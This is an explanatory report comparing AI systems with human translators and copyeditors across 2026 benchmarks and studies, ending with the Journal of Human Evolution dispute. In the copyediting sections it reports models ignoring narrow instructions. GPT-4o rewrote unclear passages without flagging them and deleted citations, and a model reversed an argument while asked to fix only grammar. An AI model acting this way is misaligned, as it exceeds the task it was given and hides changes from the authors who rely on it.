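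Literary texts were the easiest for the machines, probably because they were not selected for difficulty. The organisers used software that predicts difficulty to pick hard passages of news, speech and social media, but they had too little fiction to do the same. The English fiction was two chapters, about 9,900 words, of an amateur story from the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own. The Japanese fiction came from two stories by Yamamoto Shūgorō, published in 1938 and 1942 and chosen partly because modern readers find the prose accessible. Raters scored passages that averaged between 115 and 165 words. The result suggests that machines translate plain narrative well one passage at a time, but the test would not show whether a narrator's voice drifts over 300 pages.

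Speech was the hardest category, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts full of misheard words. The people who translated the Czech recordings into German and Ukrainian first corrected the transcript against the video, so they had information that systems using only the transcript lacked.

Automatic scores can also be badly wrong. In the contest, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, yet human raters placed it considerably lower.

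### The 2026 competition

For the 2026 contest, WMT attached instructions to each text, such as to write formally, follow a glossary or keep a file format intact, and counted any breach as a translation error (WMT 2026). The organisers also encouraged translators to produce references by correcting machine output, and dropped human references for many language pairs. Of the 16 pairs that Kanojia and colleagues studied, ten had none. Four of those ten, from English into Simplified Chinese, Korean, Russian and Ukrainian, were in the 2025 contest, for which the organisers had commissioned human translations. The organisers thus stopped buying a small amount of translation, but they still pay people to rate the results.

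Kanojia and colleagues entered the contest with a system in which seven models translated each document and automatic scores determined which version to submit. They later reanalysed the contest's human ratings, which came from 383 annotators. Human translations existed for six language pairs: English into German, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, Czech into German, and Chinese into Japanese. The table compares ratings of the submitted machine translations and the human translations of the same passages, on a scale of 0 to 100.

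| Human version | Type of text | Passages | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated from scratch | Speech | 267 | 69.2 | 83.4 |
| Translated from scratch | Everything else | 1,096 | 80.2 | 83.8 |
| Post-edited machine draft | Speech | 309 | 63.9 | 83.4 |
| Post-edited machine draft | Everything else | 1,161 | 77.5 | 79.7 |

Translators working from scratch scored almost the same on speech as on other text, while machine translations scored 11 points lower on speech. The machine translations were indistinguishable from translations made from scratch on software text, and from post-edited translations on news.

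The strongest machine systems did better than this entry. Its automatic scoring often rated a small translation model above GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and human raters strongly disagreed. The entry came within about two points of the six strongest systems in the contest where it used one of the two larger models, but trailed them by 14 to 17 points where it used a smaller one.

By a rough calculation, the strongest systems come close to the human translators. In the six language pairs with human versions, the systems led this entry by about 5.3 points on average, weighted by the number of passages, and the human versions led it by 5.7 or 5.8. The two sets of passages overlap only partly, so the difference is too small to interpret. But these figures are hard to reconcile with a large human advantage on everyday text between well-resourced languages.

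Overall, translation from scratch came first among the 44 systems in these pairs. Human post-editing came eighth when each passage counted equally and second when each document did, because every spoken document counted as a single passage. Speech made up about two-thirds of the documents in Kanojia and colleagues' entry but only a fifth of the passages. A client with a video to subtitle and a client with a software manual could draw opposite conclusions from the same contest.

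### Fluent sentences that go wrong

Average scores hide the kind of mistake that makes a reader stop trusting a translation. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, collected examples of these mistakes, including this sentence for translation into Czech:

"The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record."

The English word "nurse" can refer to a man or a woman, but the Czech words for it are masculine or feminine. In a sentence about a men's record, Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" as *sestry*, the feminine word. Their Czech sentences are fluent, but the word is a common-sense error, not a matter of taste, because only men can hold a men's record. The human translator wrote *zdravotníci*, a masculine word for health workers.

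In another sentence, a speaker who is apparently discussing a racehorse says "He was enthusiastic today and travelling beautifully". In racing, a horse that is travelling well is running easily. Google Translate used *cestoval*, the verb for going on a journey, while the human translator used *cválal*, "galloped". A human rater gave Google's version 70 out of 100, the lowest of the four translations, but its automatic score of 86 was the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that the horse ran splendidly and got 100 from the rater, 10 more than the human translator.

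Zouhar and colleagues collected 3,456 examples in 109 languages from volunteers, each with a human translation and written rules that a correct translation must satisfy. One rule, for example, is that the nurses in a text must not be made female. On the 911 examples chosen for scoring, Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied all the rules about 40 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol about a third of the time, and Google Translate under 4 per cent. These scores don't measure performance on ordinary text, because volunteers could submit an example only if at least eight of ten machine translations failed it and the human translation passed.

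In a smaller test, 22 people fluent in both languages rated translations of 317 examples. Without seeing the rules, they gave the human translations 81.4 on average and Gemini's 77.0. When they saw the rules, the averages were 90.8 and 68.1. The rules may have steered them toward the human translations, since the same volunteer usually wrote both. Still, bilingual readers looking for errors seem to have missed many that the volunteers thought important, and a client who can't read the target language would miss more.

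### Models as post-editors

Kanojia and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.5 could do the correcting that agencies now pay translators for. They gave it their selected translations and asked for a better final version, and it rewrote more than 99 per cent of the documents. When they told it to change only what it had confirmed to be wrong, it still rewrote more than 98 per cent, although the problem they most wanted to fix affected fewer than 5 per cent.

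Human post-editors are more restrained, but the share of documents changed is a poor measure of the difference. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) studied 960 English passages that people had translated into 54 languages and other people had then revised. The revisers changed 42.8 per cent of passages on average. If they changed passages independently at that rate, a document of eight passages would have a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one change. The extent of the rewriting is a better measure. Even with the stricter instructions, GPT-5.5's versions had a median similarity of between 0.56 and 0.59 to the text they started from, where 1 would mean no change.

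Marmonier and colleagues asked six open models, small enough for a university to run, to improve the same human drafts. Human revisers tended to change wording that followed the English too literally, while the models tended to leave it alone and rewrite the translator's idiomatic phrases. Overall, the models' changes still made the text less literal. Replacing idiomatic phrases looks like a failure of taste more than of accuracy, since the duller replacement may also be correct.

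Only the largest Gemma model, with 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), improved the drafts according to MetricX. It cut the error score from 3.02 to 2.76 when it could reason before answering. The other models left the drafts about the same or made them worse. But MetricX compared each result with the human reviser's final text. For the 57 per cent of passages that the reviser had left alone, the draft was already a perfect match, so any change could only look like a loss. The score can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one. (The next section describes how ChatGPT over-edited English prose.)

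Every model's own translations were also more literal than the human ones, though newer models came closer. When asked to revise their translations repeatedly, the models moved steadily away from the English wording, much as people do between drafts.

### Languages with little data

Kazakh, Sinhala and many other languages have far less text online than English or German, so models have had less to learn from. They sometimes translate into the wrong language. When Kanojia and colleagues used automatic scores to pick the best of their machine translations, 51 of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh came out in Russian. Of those meant to be in Belarusian, 50 came out in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. For a few lines of film dialogue, a fluent Russian version scored better than a correct Kazakh one on all three automatic measures. The researchers had to add a separate program to check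 which language each text was in.

*Confident but Wrong* (Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) measures how much professionals correct machine translations from English into Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka. Its dataset has about 66,000 English sentences, each with a machine translation and a professional's corrected version. Translation edit rate is roughly the number of word changes needed per 100 words of the corrected text. For Google Translate's drafts, it was about 8 for news, 15 for Wikipedia articles, 24 for mathematics and health, and 25 for literature. A translator paid the same discounted rate for every subject would have far fewer corrections to make on news for the same pay.

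A language model that sorted 200 of the literary corrections by type classed 49.5 per cent as purely stylistic, and three native speakers broadly confirmed its labels on a smaller sample. Wijesiri and colleagues trained small models on the corrections to post-edit drafts. Every model made the literary drafts worse. In a sample of 200 literary sentences that all needed changes, one model left 71.5 per cent unchanged and matched the professional's correction in only 4 per cent. The corrections to news and Wikipedia text were more consistent, and the models' edits improved those drafts on average.

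Machine translation is improving quickly. Tencent reports that its translation model's score on 64 less-resourced languages paired with English rose from about 68 to 93 out of 100 in one generation. The earlier model officially covered only 38 languages, so much of the gain came from training on languages that had been left out. Two language models scored the translations. Zouhar and colleagues found that generic model judges ranked translation systems quite differently from human raters, while judges that checked specific rules agreed closely with the human ranking. The size of Tencent's gain is therefore uncertain, but the choice of judges is unlikely to explain all 25 points.

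### What translators say the tests leave out

Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 19 translators for about 45 minutes each in January and February 2026 for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026). The translators worked in 11 languages and in fields from medicine to religious texts, and had from a few years to more than 60 years of experience. Most accepted computer tools, including AI, as long as a trained translator used them and checked the result. They also worried that clients would stop using trained translators.

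The translators' idea of quality depended on the job. Legal and medical translators cared most about consistency and literal accuracy. Those who worked on software had to fit text into buttons and menus. One who translated advertising and news said, "if you're writing about meditation, it has to be meditative". Several translators said they read the whole text before starting, to identify its technical terms, tone and intended audience, and some also researched the author.

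This is a reasonable complaint against a single score out of 100, but the 2026 tests partly answer it. WMT now attaches a brief to each text. When Zouhar and colleagues showed models the specific rules for an example before translation, the average share of examples passed rose from 7.3 to 89.8 per cent. When the models had to work out their own rules first, it rose only to 13 per cent. The models could usually follow a good brief but were poor at writing one. "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them", the organisers' paper on a separate WMT contest on specialist vocabulary, reaches a similar conclusion, judging by its title as listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*.

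The preparation translators describe mostly consists of working out what the brief should say. An agency could therefore let a machine write the sentences and still need someone to read the text first, decide what could go wrong and check for it. That person would do a smaller but more expert part of the old job. Some rules in the brief would still not help much. Zouhar and colleagues point out that telling a model to write a creative pun doesn't explain how to write one.

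The interviews can't show how many translators hold these views. The researchers recruited the 19 interviewees through personal contacts and social media, and seven of them worked with Spanish. All 19 had an interest in the conclusion that translation needs a trained person.

### Good enough, and getting better

Many clients don't need a translation that a professional would admire. Zouhar and colleagues paid about 20 US cents to translate some 20,000 words by machine (a thousand examples averaging 20 words each). The agency in the earlier invented example would charge €2,000 for the same amount of text. A company that wants the gist of a competitor's website has no good reason to pay that. And if fluent readers rate Gemini's version within five points of a person's until someone points out the mistakes, many clients will never learn of them.

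Unnoticed errors do little harm only when nothing depends on them. A wrong preposition in a hotel description hardly hurts the hotel, but a patient who follows a mistranslated instruction can't tell from the fluent sentence that it is wrong. The interviews suggest that translators distinguish sharply between these cases, while the price per word is often the same for both.

Newer models are also narrowing the gap, and test results go out of date quickly. Entrants to the 2026 contest submitted their translations by early July, before the current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic came out. In a sample of 5,000 real requests, 56 per cent of the outputs from Tencent's earlier model contained at least one inaccuracy, and its newer model reduced the share with mistranslations by 43 per cent. If the two figures measure the same thing, about a third of the newer model's outputs still contain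 an error of meaning. Clients who need accuracy therefore still have to check the translations, as with the GDPval tasks described earlier.

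## Two tests of ChatGPT against professional editors

The draft a copyeditor receives is already in the right language and usually mostly correct, so much of the skill is in leaving correct text unchanged. An editor who changes everything will score too well on a test that counts only the errors fixed. Two studies published in 2026 gave the same texts to ChatGPT and to professional editors and examined the changes each made. Both studies are small, and OpenAI has since replaced the models they tested several times.

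### Eight paragraphs by Ugandan researchers

Journals sometimes reject papers for poor English, and most researchers in low-income countries can't afford a copyeditor. *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?* (August, Gray and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cheap software could help. Two Ugandan researchers who had been through a University of Michigan writing programme let the team use their draft papers on sexual and reproductive health. The team tested eight paragraphs, the second from each paper's introduction, methods, results and discussion.

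In October 2024, they gave the paragraphs one at a time to GPT-4o, through a private version run by the university. They also ran them through the free version of Grammarly, a grammar checker. The human edits came from a professional copyeditor who worked for the programme. She had agreed months earlier to share her edits on two papers, but didn't know which two.

GPT-4o's instructions were to copyedit the text so that it was ready for a journal, correct listed errors, such as those in spelling, tenses and punctuation, and improve clarity, readability, flow and style. Where the meaning was unclear, the model had to leave the passage alone and point out the problem. The copyeditor had similar guidelines.

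Four members of the team sorted the changes by type and judged whether each readability change improved the text, worsened it or did neither.

| | GPT-4o | Grammarly | Copyeditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Grammar | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Punctuation, spacing and capitals | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Unclear passages flagged | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Readability: better | 51 | 2 | 19 |
| Readability: neutral | 20 | 3 | 1 |
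| Readability: worse | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 101 | 10 | 37 |

GPT-4o also removed ten pieces of key information from one paper, including citations and a reference to a table. August and colleagues hadn't planned for such removals, so they added a category for them afterwards and left them out of the totals.

The copyeditor flagged almost one unclear passage per paragraph with the author queries described in the opening section. GPT-4o was also instructed to flag unclear passages, but it flagged none and rewrote them according to its own interpretation. When a model rewrites an unclear sentence smoothly, the author may not notice that the new meaning is a guess.

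### Who checks the 83 changes

By a simple count, GPT-4o improved readability more than the copyeditor did. It made 51 changes that improved readability and 12 that harmed it, a net gain of 39, while she made 19 that improved it and 1 that harmed it, a net gain of 18. But 32 of GPT-4o's 83 changes (39 per cent) were useless or harmful, compared with 2 of the copyeditor's 21 (10 per cent).

The net figure also assumes that a bad change costs exactly as much as a good one gains. Suppose it costs *k* times as much. An author who accepted every change would do equally well with either editor when

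51 − 12*k* = 19 − *k*, so *k* = 32 ÷ 11 ≈ 2.9.

The copyeditor's version is better if a harmful change does more than about three times as much damage as a helpful one does good. Counting the ten deletions as harmful changes lowers the threshold to about 1.5 times. A missing citation in a scientific paper surely does more harm than a slightly smoother sentence does good, so the copyeditor's version was probably the safer one to submit unchecked.

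An author can check GPT-4o's version herself, but she has to read 83 changes to find the 51 good ones, and spot the deletions as well. GPT-4o returned the text with its changes unmarked, and the team spent about 30 minutes per paper producing a version with tracked changes. The copyeditor took 3.75 hours on one whole paper and 4 on the other, which would cost between $206 and $280 a paper at the American rates of $55 to $70 an hour that August and colleagues cite. Researchers writing in a second language are often the ones who most need a free alternative, but they may also find it hardest to tell a good change from a bad one.

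In a pilot, the university's service blocked some sample paragraphs before they could be edited, because its content filter flagged words about women's health, such as those for pregnancy and anatomy. The filter was a setting on that one service, but researchers in women's health would run into it often.

The study's main weakness is that the team judged the work of its own programme's copyeditor, which August and colleagues acknowledge may have favoured her. She also had the whole paper while GPT-4o saw one paragraph at a time, although none of her edits to these paragraphs referred to anything elsewhere. GPT-4o made 14 changes to punctuation, spacing and capitals, and the copyeditor made four. Some of the difference could be mistakes she missed, but nobody counted the errors each editor left behind. The prompt also asked for better style, which made problems more likely. The team tried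 splitting it into narrower requests, but only on one paragraph, where the results were much the same.

An earlier test by Lechien and colleagues, summarised by August and colleagues, did have a list of errors, the 171 that a professional service had found in four medical manuscripts. ChatGPT-4 corrected 86 of them, 84 per cent appropriately, so it properly fixed about 72, or 42 per cent of the total. It caught every error of subject-verb agreement but only 39 per cent of the vocabulary errors. Models are now far better at finding errors, but they are still worse at choosing words than at applying rules.

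### Four Dutch business letters

In the second study, ChatGPT had a freer task. For *Can ChatGPT Do the Same?*, Janssen, Raven and colleagues (2026) asked three editors, each with more than 20 years' experience, to rewrite four Dutch business letters and emails of 13 to 29 sentences. They told the editors only to make each one a good letter, because clients rarely tell editors more than that. They recorded the editors' screens and interviewed them straight afterwards.

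They then gave ChatGPT the same letters in late 2023 or early 2024, with three different prompts:

- The simple prompt asked it to make the text reader-friendly.
- The B1 prompt asked it to rewrite the text at B1, the intermediate level on a European scale for language learners, which calls for familiar words and plain sentences.
- The process prompt had eight steps modelled on the way the editors worked, such as identifying the purpose and audience, putting the main message first, avoiding certain faults of style, and checking that the result was at B1.

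LiNT, a program developed at Dutch universities, measured 13 features that affect how easy each version is to read. The table gives three of them, along with Janssen and colleagues' verdict on accuracy. Lower numbers mean easier text in the first two columns, and higher numbers mean more personal text in the third.

| Version | Unfamiliar words (score) | Words per clause | Personal pronouns (score) | Factual errors |
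|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original letters | 1.85 | 9.9 | 106 | |
| Editors | 1.47 | 8.5 | 135 | None |
| ChatGPT, simple prompt | 1.89 | 10.4 | 96 | Yes |
| ChatGPT, B1 prompt | 1.25 | 7.2 | 142 | None |
| ChatGPT, process prompt | 1.44 | 8.2 | 130 | Yes |

ChatGPT did about as well as the editors with the B1 prompt. With the simple prompt, it made the letters no easier to read and introduced mistakes.

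One of the letters came from a company that handles sick leave and similar matters for employers. It explained how to claim maternity benefit for an employee about to go on leave. ChatGPT's simple version began, "Congratulations on the upcoming expansion of your team!" But the team was about to be a person short for at least 16 weeks. Janssen and colleagues think pregnancy and congratulations often appeared together in the model's training text. This is a failure of common sense, as the term was used earlier, since anyone who pictured the situation would see the problem.

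Other mistakes in the same letter were more likely to cost someone money. The original told the employer to apply between four and two weeks before the leave began, but the rewrite said no later than four weeks before, "but no later than two weeks before". The original also explained that sick days in a certain period before the birth would be deducted from the employee's leave. ChatGPT wrote only that illness "may affect" its length. With the process prompt, ChatGPT misstated who pays the benefit to whom.

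The editors made no errors of this kind, except perhaps a small one by the editor the study calls Ann. The original letter didn't specify who decides which benefit the employee gets. Ann made the passive sentence active by writing that "we determine" this, although the company sending the letter doesn't pay the benefit and presumably has no say in it.

A prompt based on the experts' own method did worse than a single short request. Janssen and colleagues suggest that B1 gave the model one clear target, while the longer prompt had several rewriting steps that could each introduce errors. That may be right, but they ran each prompt only once on each letter, and the errors might have appeared elsewhere in a second run.

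A client who asked ChatGPT for a reader-friendly letter got a poor one, but a client who knew to ask for B1 got one about as readable as a professional's. All three editors said they aimed for B1 without being told to. The translation tests in the previous section similarly found that models did far better with specific rules than when they had to work out the rules themselves. But a client can learn to ask for B1 in a minute, so a machine can easily take over this part of an editor's expertise.

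Another part of editing, questioning the client, is harder to put in a prompt. An editor called Hank told the researchers that in a real job he would have asked the company, "Should you send this letter?" Like the copyeditor who flagged unclear passages, he would have consulted the client before changing the text. He had nobody to ask in the study, so it couldn't measure how much asking would have helped.

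The editors took 13 minutes per letter on average and all worked for the same agency. No outside readers compared the versions blind. LiNT can't detect a wrong date or an unfortunate greeting.

### Over-editing by newer models

Researchers who work on correcting grammar distinguish minimal edits, the smallest changes that make a sentence correct, from fluency edits, which make it sound better. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) describes years of attempts to write prompts that limit models to minimal edits. In one early study, changing only the prompt's wording switched a GPT model from one kind of editing to the other. ChatGPT was asked to make both kinds of edits to the Ugandan papers, so a narrower prompt might have prevented some of the 32 useless or harmful changes.

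Newer models change too much even when the request is narrow. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised the essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. They tried several instructions, including one to make only necessary corrections and one to fix only grammar.

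The researchers measured changes in vocabulary by comparing how often each word appeared before and after revision. A score of 0 means that both versions use the same words in the same proportions, and higher scores mean that they have less vocabulary in common. Students' own revisions scored around 0.2 to 0.3. When asked for a general revision, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476 and GPT-5 mini nearly three times the students' level. The models replaced pronouns with nouns and adjectives, which made the essays more formal and less personal. Even when told to make only necessary corrections, they cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent, whereas students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent.

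The changes also affected the argument. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of slowly adding self-driving cars, and that perhaps America wasn't ready. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, so the passage contradicted itself.

The comparison is not quite fair to the models. The experts' comments often concerned claims and evidence, so a model told to follow them while fixing only grammar had conflicting instructions. But changes in emotional language were even larger without the comments, which suggests that the comments were not the main cause. The comparison also used smaller, cheaper versions of the models, and its human baseline came from students revising their own essays. A copyeditor might change someone else's text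 more or less than the students changed their own.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026), a much larger study, seems at first to disagree. Three open models edited 1,000 human-written documents, from Wikipedia pages to Reddit stories, using 31 prompts, which produced 273,420 edited texts. Text that a model writes from scratch has an unusually varied vocabulary, but editing raised variety only slightly. Editing most clearly affected lexical density, the proportion of words that carry content, such as nouns and adjectives.

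The two studies measured different things. Shan and colleagues measured how varied a text's words are, and a model could replace half of an author's words without changing that. Their result on density could also come from models replacing pronouns with nouns. Neither measure shows whether a change improved the text.

In a pilot for *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), 20 experts in the relevant fields rated scientific texts that a model had improved as more understandable and more exciting, although they also expressed negative views of language models. The improved texts contained longer and more complex words. Readers can judge whether a paragraph is clear, but they usually can't tell whether it still means what its author intended. Authors are best placed to check this by comparing the edited text with the original. In a 2023 study that August and colleagues cite,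 authors reviewed ChatGPT's edits to their own papers and noticed that it tended to "fancy up" their prose, but they weren't sure this was an improvement.

### Finding planted errors

Finding mistakes is a separate skill from rewriting well, and it is easier to score because researchers can insert known errors into a text and count how many a model finds. The largest such test of ordinary prose is ErrataBench, which Sapek describes in *The best AI model for proofreading (we tested them all)*. It tested 54 models on 99,000 words of novels, legal text, technical manuals and other writing. The test comes from the company Sapek founded, which sells Revise, an editing program that gives its users access to most of the leading models.

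In the autumn of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol came first, correctly fixing 96.5 per cent of the planted errors. GPT-6 Astra fixed 96.1 per cent and Claude Opus 5 fixed 95.7 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol left 2.3 per cent of the errors untouched, so it must have corrected about 1.2 per cent wrongly. Across all the models, spelling and word form were easiest, with about 92 per cent of errors fixed, and meaning, flow and style were hardest, with about 82 per cent.

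These scores are much better than ChatGPT's 42 per cent on the medical manuscripts, although the tests are too different for an exact comparison. Sapek notes that the result doesn't measure every unwanted change elsewhere in the document, and GPT-4o made such changes to the Ugandan papers. Models also planted the errors, and they may be better at finding the kinds of mistake models invent than the kinds people make.

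In a much smaller independent test for *LLMs for Technical Editing*, an editor planted 23 errors in a published article and asked two of Anthropic's models to find them. Claude Fable 5 found 21 and Claude Opus 4.8 found 16. The models were best at finding errors that require understanding the text. Both caught a sentence that swapped the definitions of two terms explained earlier, and both found all four errors of logic and structure. But Opus 4.8 missed the doubled word in "short and and snappy". Both missed a "they're" that should have been "it's", and flagged only the shape of its apostrophe.

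Their advice on repairs was worse. The editor had moved a paragraph to the wrong section, and both models noticed a problem but recommended cutting the paragraph instead of moving it back. When asked which section the article needed least, each chose the section that the other wanted to keep. Opus 4.8 also reported a mistake in a correct sentence. The editor admits to being biased against the corporate obsession with AI, and one article can't give a reliable percentage, but the answer key is public and the examples are easy to check.

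Some of a copyeditor's consistency checks don't need a language model. Ozaki (2026), in *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work*, tested 20 models on editorial tasks. Ozaki chose models small enough to run on a desktop workstation because journals may not be free to send unpublished papers to an outside service. Seventeen of the models checked an invented manuscript that broke a biophysics journal's instructions for authors in 40 places. The best model found 36 violations in about 12 minutes. A 220-line script that used only text patterns and arithmetic found 31 in less than a tenth of a second, including tables numbered in the wrong order, which every run of every model missed. Together, the script and the best model found all 40. Ozaki judged that only four of the violations required interpreting what a sentence meant.

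Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 harder errors in ten psychology papers. These were research mistakes, such as faulty statistics or unsupported causal claims, which a copyeditor would mostly leave to referees. Litvak gave the papers to 11 systems, including two commercial reviewing tools. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors.

| Test | Kind of error | Planted | Best single system |
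|---|---|---|---|
| Sapek | Errors in general prose | Not given as a total | 96.5% |
| *LLMs for Technical Editing* | Errors in one article | 23 | 21 (91%) |
| Ozaki | Breaches of a journal's house style | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| Litvak | Errors of research | 100 | 71 (71%) |

None of the four tests gave the same texts to a professional, so it is unclear whether a good copyeditor would score above or below 96 per cent. Most also provide little information about false alarms, which matter most in text that is already clean. *CLFEC* (2026), a study of Chinese proofreading, ran three commercial proofreading programs over two million characters of professional writing, mostly from government websites, and confirmed an average of only about four errors per 10,000 characters.

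Suppose a model finds all four errors in such a text but also makes one needless change per 500 characters (an invented rate). It will make 20 needless changes in the text's 10,000 characters, so only one in six of its changes will correct an error. The same model would look excellent on a test text full of planted errors.

### Missing text

Models are worse at noticing missing text than at noticing errors in the text that remains. In Litvak's test, every system missed the same seven errors, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask about the omission, because researchers who leave out inconvenient measures can make a chance result look real. The copyeditor in the opening section did a simpler version of this task by noticing that a text promised six variables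 but explained only five.

This is a problem for anyone who plans to have one model edit and another check, because the editing model may make the kind of error that the checking model is least likely to catch. GPT-4o removed citations from one of the Ugandan papers, and a second model given only the edited version would have had little sign that anything was missing. A person using tracked changes can see a deletion at once. Litvak cites an earlier test, from 2025, in which models were poor at finding removed passages even when given both versions, though newer models may be better.

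The damage that newer models do to documents seems to consist less of deletions and more of errors. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) measured the damage models do when users have them edit a document repeatedly. Deletion accounted for 70 to 73 per cent of the damage by weaker models such as GPT-4o, but only 22 to 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the rest was content that the model had altered incorrectly or made up. These shares don't show that newer models do more damage. But a plausible wrong number is harder to notice than a missing sentence, even with tracked changes, because it looks just like the many harmless replacements on an edited page.

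### Authors who proofread with chatbots

Writers who test the tools on their own work know what they meant, so they can recognise a false alarm immediately. ANIAT's *Proofreading with ChatGPT* (2025) goes through one such test comment by comment. The blogger, who usually had his computer read each post aloud, gave ChatGPT a post he had already published and asked it to list typographical and grammatical errors without changing anything.

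ChatGPT made 14 comments, and four led him to a real mistake. The best was that he had switched two letters in a string of four. ChatGPT also flagged a semicolon that should have been a colon, but reported it as a missing comma. The other ten comments were wrong or concerned style. In one, ChatGPT warned him about a number and then confirmed that it was correct. He concluded that the exercise had improved the post, though he had wasted time on mistakes that weren't there.

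He then changed the instructions to ask only for actual errors, not style suggestions. In *LLM proofreading update* (2025), written later the same month, he reported that this produced an acceptably small number of false alarms. ChatGPT did better than Claude overall, but each found errors the other missed. He was still using both in December. According to *Final (?) version of my LLM proofreading macro* (2025), Claude had recently told him that a version of Apple's watch software he had named correctly didn't exist.

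A logician had the same experience with a whole book. *Proof-reading, with a bit of help from LLMs* (2026) describes how he prepared the third edition of his introduction to category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had all read it chapter by chapter before publication, and he was fairly confident it was clean. When he checked it again in April, Claude found more errors. Gemini then found others in the same files, and much less than half of its list overlapped with Claude's. By then he had stopped selling the paperback for a while, as he explains in *Categorical update*. After he had been through the whole book with both models, ChatGPT found still more errors.

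He had repeatedly missed some of these errors himself, and he thought a human proofreader would have needed some understanding of the mathematics to spot them. ChatGPT's final pass found over a quarter of the worst mistakes on his list, those that could have misled or puzzled a reader. The models also found about three times as many trivial slips. He was surprised at how many basic typos each model missed.

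A small overlap between two proofreaders is a warning that many errors remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude finds 40 errors and Gemini finds 40, and that 16 are on both lists. Gemini has found 16 of Claude's 40, or 40 per cent. If it finds errors at the same rate in the rest of the book, its 40 errors are 40 per cent of the total:

total ≈ (40 × 40) ÷ 16 = 100.

Together the two models have found 40 + 40 − 16 = 64 errors, so about 36 are still in the book. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking a first catch and counting the marked fish in a second. This estimate depends on the two models missing errors independently. If some errors are hard for every model, as Litvak's seven deletions are, more than 36 will remain.

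The sum also explains why adding a different model helps more than running the same one again. Litvak ran the general-purpose models on the same papers three times, and the repeat runs found no additional errors. Pooling the results of different models raised the number caught from 71 to 91, or 93 with the commercial tools. The logician advises using all three models, and paying for the better versions if the project is a book.

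Both authors publish their own work, and neither mentions dropping a paid proofreader. The blogger replaced nothing and still has his computer read his posts aloud, and the logician spent several more weeks on his book than he had intended. Both cases are augmentation in the terms used here, because each author did a more thorough job of a task that was already his.

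## Copyeditors' jobs and the dispute at the Journal of Human Evolution

A publisher can stop paying for copyediting whether or not a machine does it well. In December 2024 the editors of the *Journal of Human Evolution* accused its owner, the publisher Elsevier, of ending support for a copyeditor and letting AI damage finished articles. The copyeditor had gone years earlier, and Elsevier denies that AI was involved, though the dispute became known as a protest against AI.

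### The resignation

The journal publishes research on human and primate fossils. On 26 December 2024 both editors-in-chief, the emeritus editors and all but one of the associate editors announced that they were resigning. According to Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions and other problems in scientific publishing, most of their complaints were not about software. They objected to a new rule that every editor sign a contract each year. Elsevier had also told them it would stop supporting two editors-in-chief, and then offered to keep both at half the pay rate. Authors who wanted their articles to be free to read paid $3,990, up to twice the fee at comparable Elsevier journals.

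The editors complained that in the autumn of 2023, without telling them, Elsevier had introduced AI into production, the stage at which a publisher turns an accepted manuscript into laid-out pages. The page proofs came back without capitals on any proper nouns, including countries, fossil sites and geological epochs, and without italics on the names of genera and species. "*Homo erectus* in Kenya" would have come out as "homo erectus in kenya". The editors had already formatted these papers correctly, and they said they had to persist for six months to get the problem fixed.

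The editors disclosed the use of AI in a footnote to their announcement, according to *A sad end for the Journal of Human Evolution* by Hawks, a palaeontologist who had published 17 articles in the journal. He called it the most explosive revelation. The headline of Mind Matters' *Evolution Journal Editors Resign After AI Takes Over* (2024) treated it as the main cause of the resignations. Andrea Taylor, one of the editors-in-chief who resigned, described the loss of the copyeditor and other support as "death by a thousand cuts" in Science Friday's radio interview *Why Editors At Scientific Journals Are Resigning En Masse* (2025).

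### The missing copyeditor

The editors' letter, quoted in Mind Matters, lists the end of support for a copyeditor among the changes Elsevier made over the previous ten years. Science Friday's presenter dated this change to 2019, and Taylor didn't correct him. ChatGPT came out three years later, so it can't have been the reason for the change.

The editors said that when they asked for a copyeditor, Elsevier told them not to pay attention to language, grammar, consistency or the accuracy of scientific names. They checked these anyway, because names in their field follow international codes and many of their authors come from abroad. The work therefore passed from a copyeditor to academics with other jobs (Taylor is a professor of anatomy), not to a machine, so it isn't displacement under the definition used here.

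These accounts don't include Elsevier's reason for ending the support, but the obvious guess is that it wanted to save money. Based on the estimate from the Ugandan study, copyediting would cost $206 to $280 a paper, or 5 to 7 per cent of the journal's $3,990 fee. Assuming, for illustration, that the journal publishes 100 papers a year, the total would be $20,600 to $28,000. That is trivial for Elsevier, but perhaps a tempting saving for whoever manages a single journal's budget.

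### Elsevier's denial and the editors' answer

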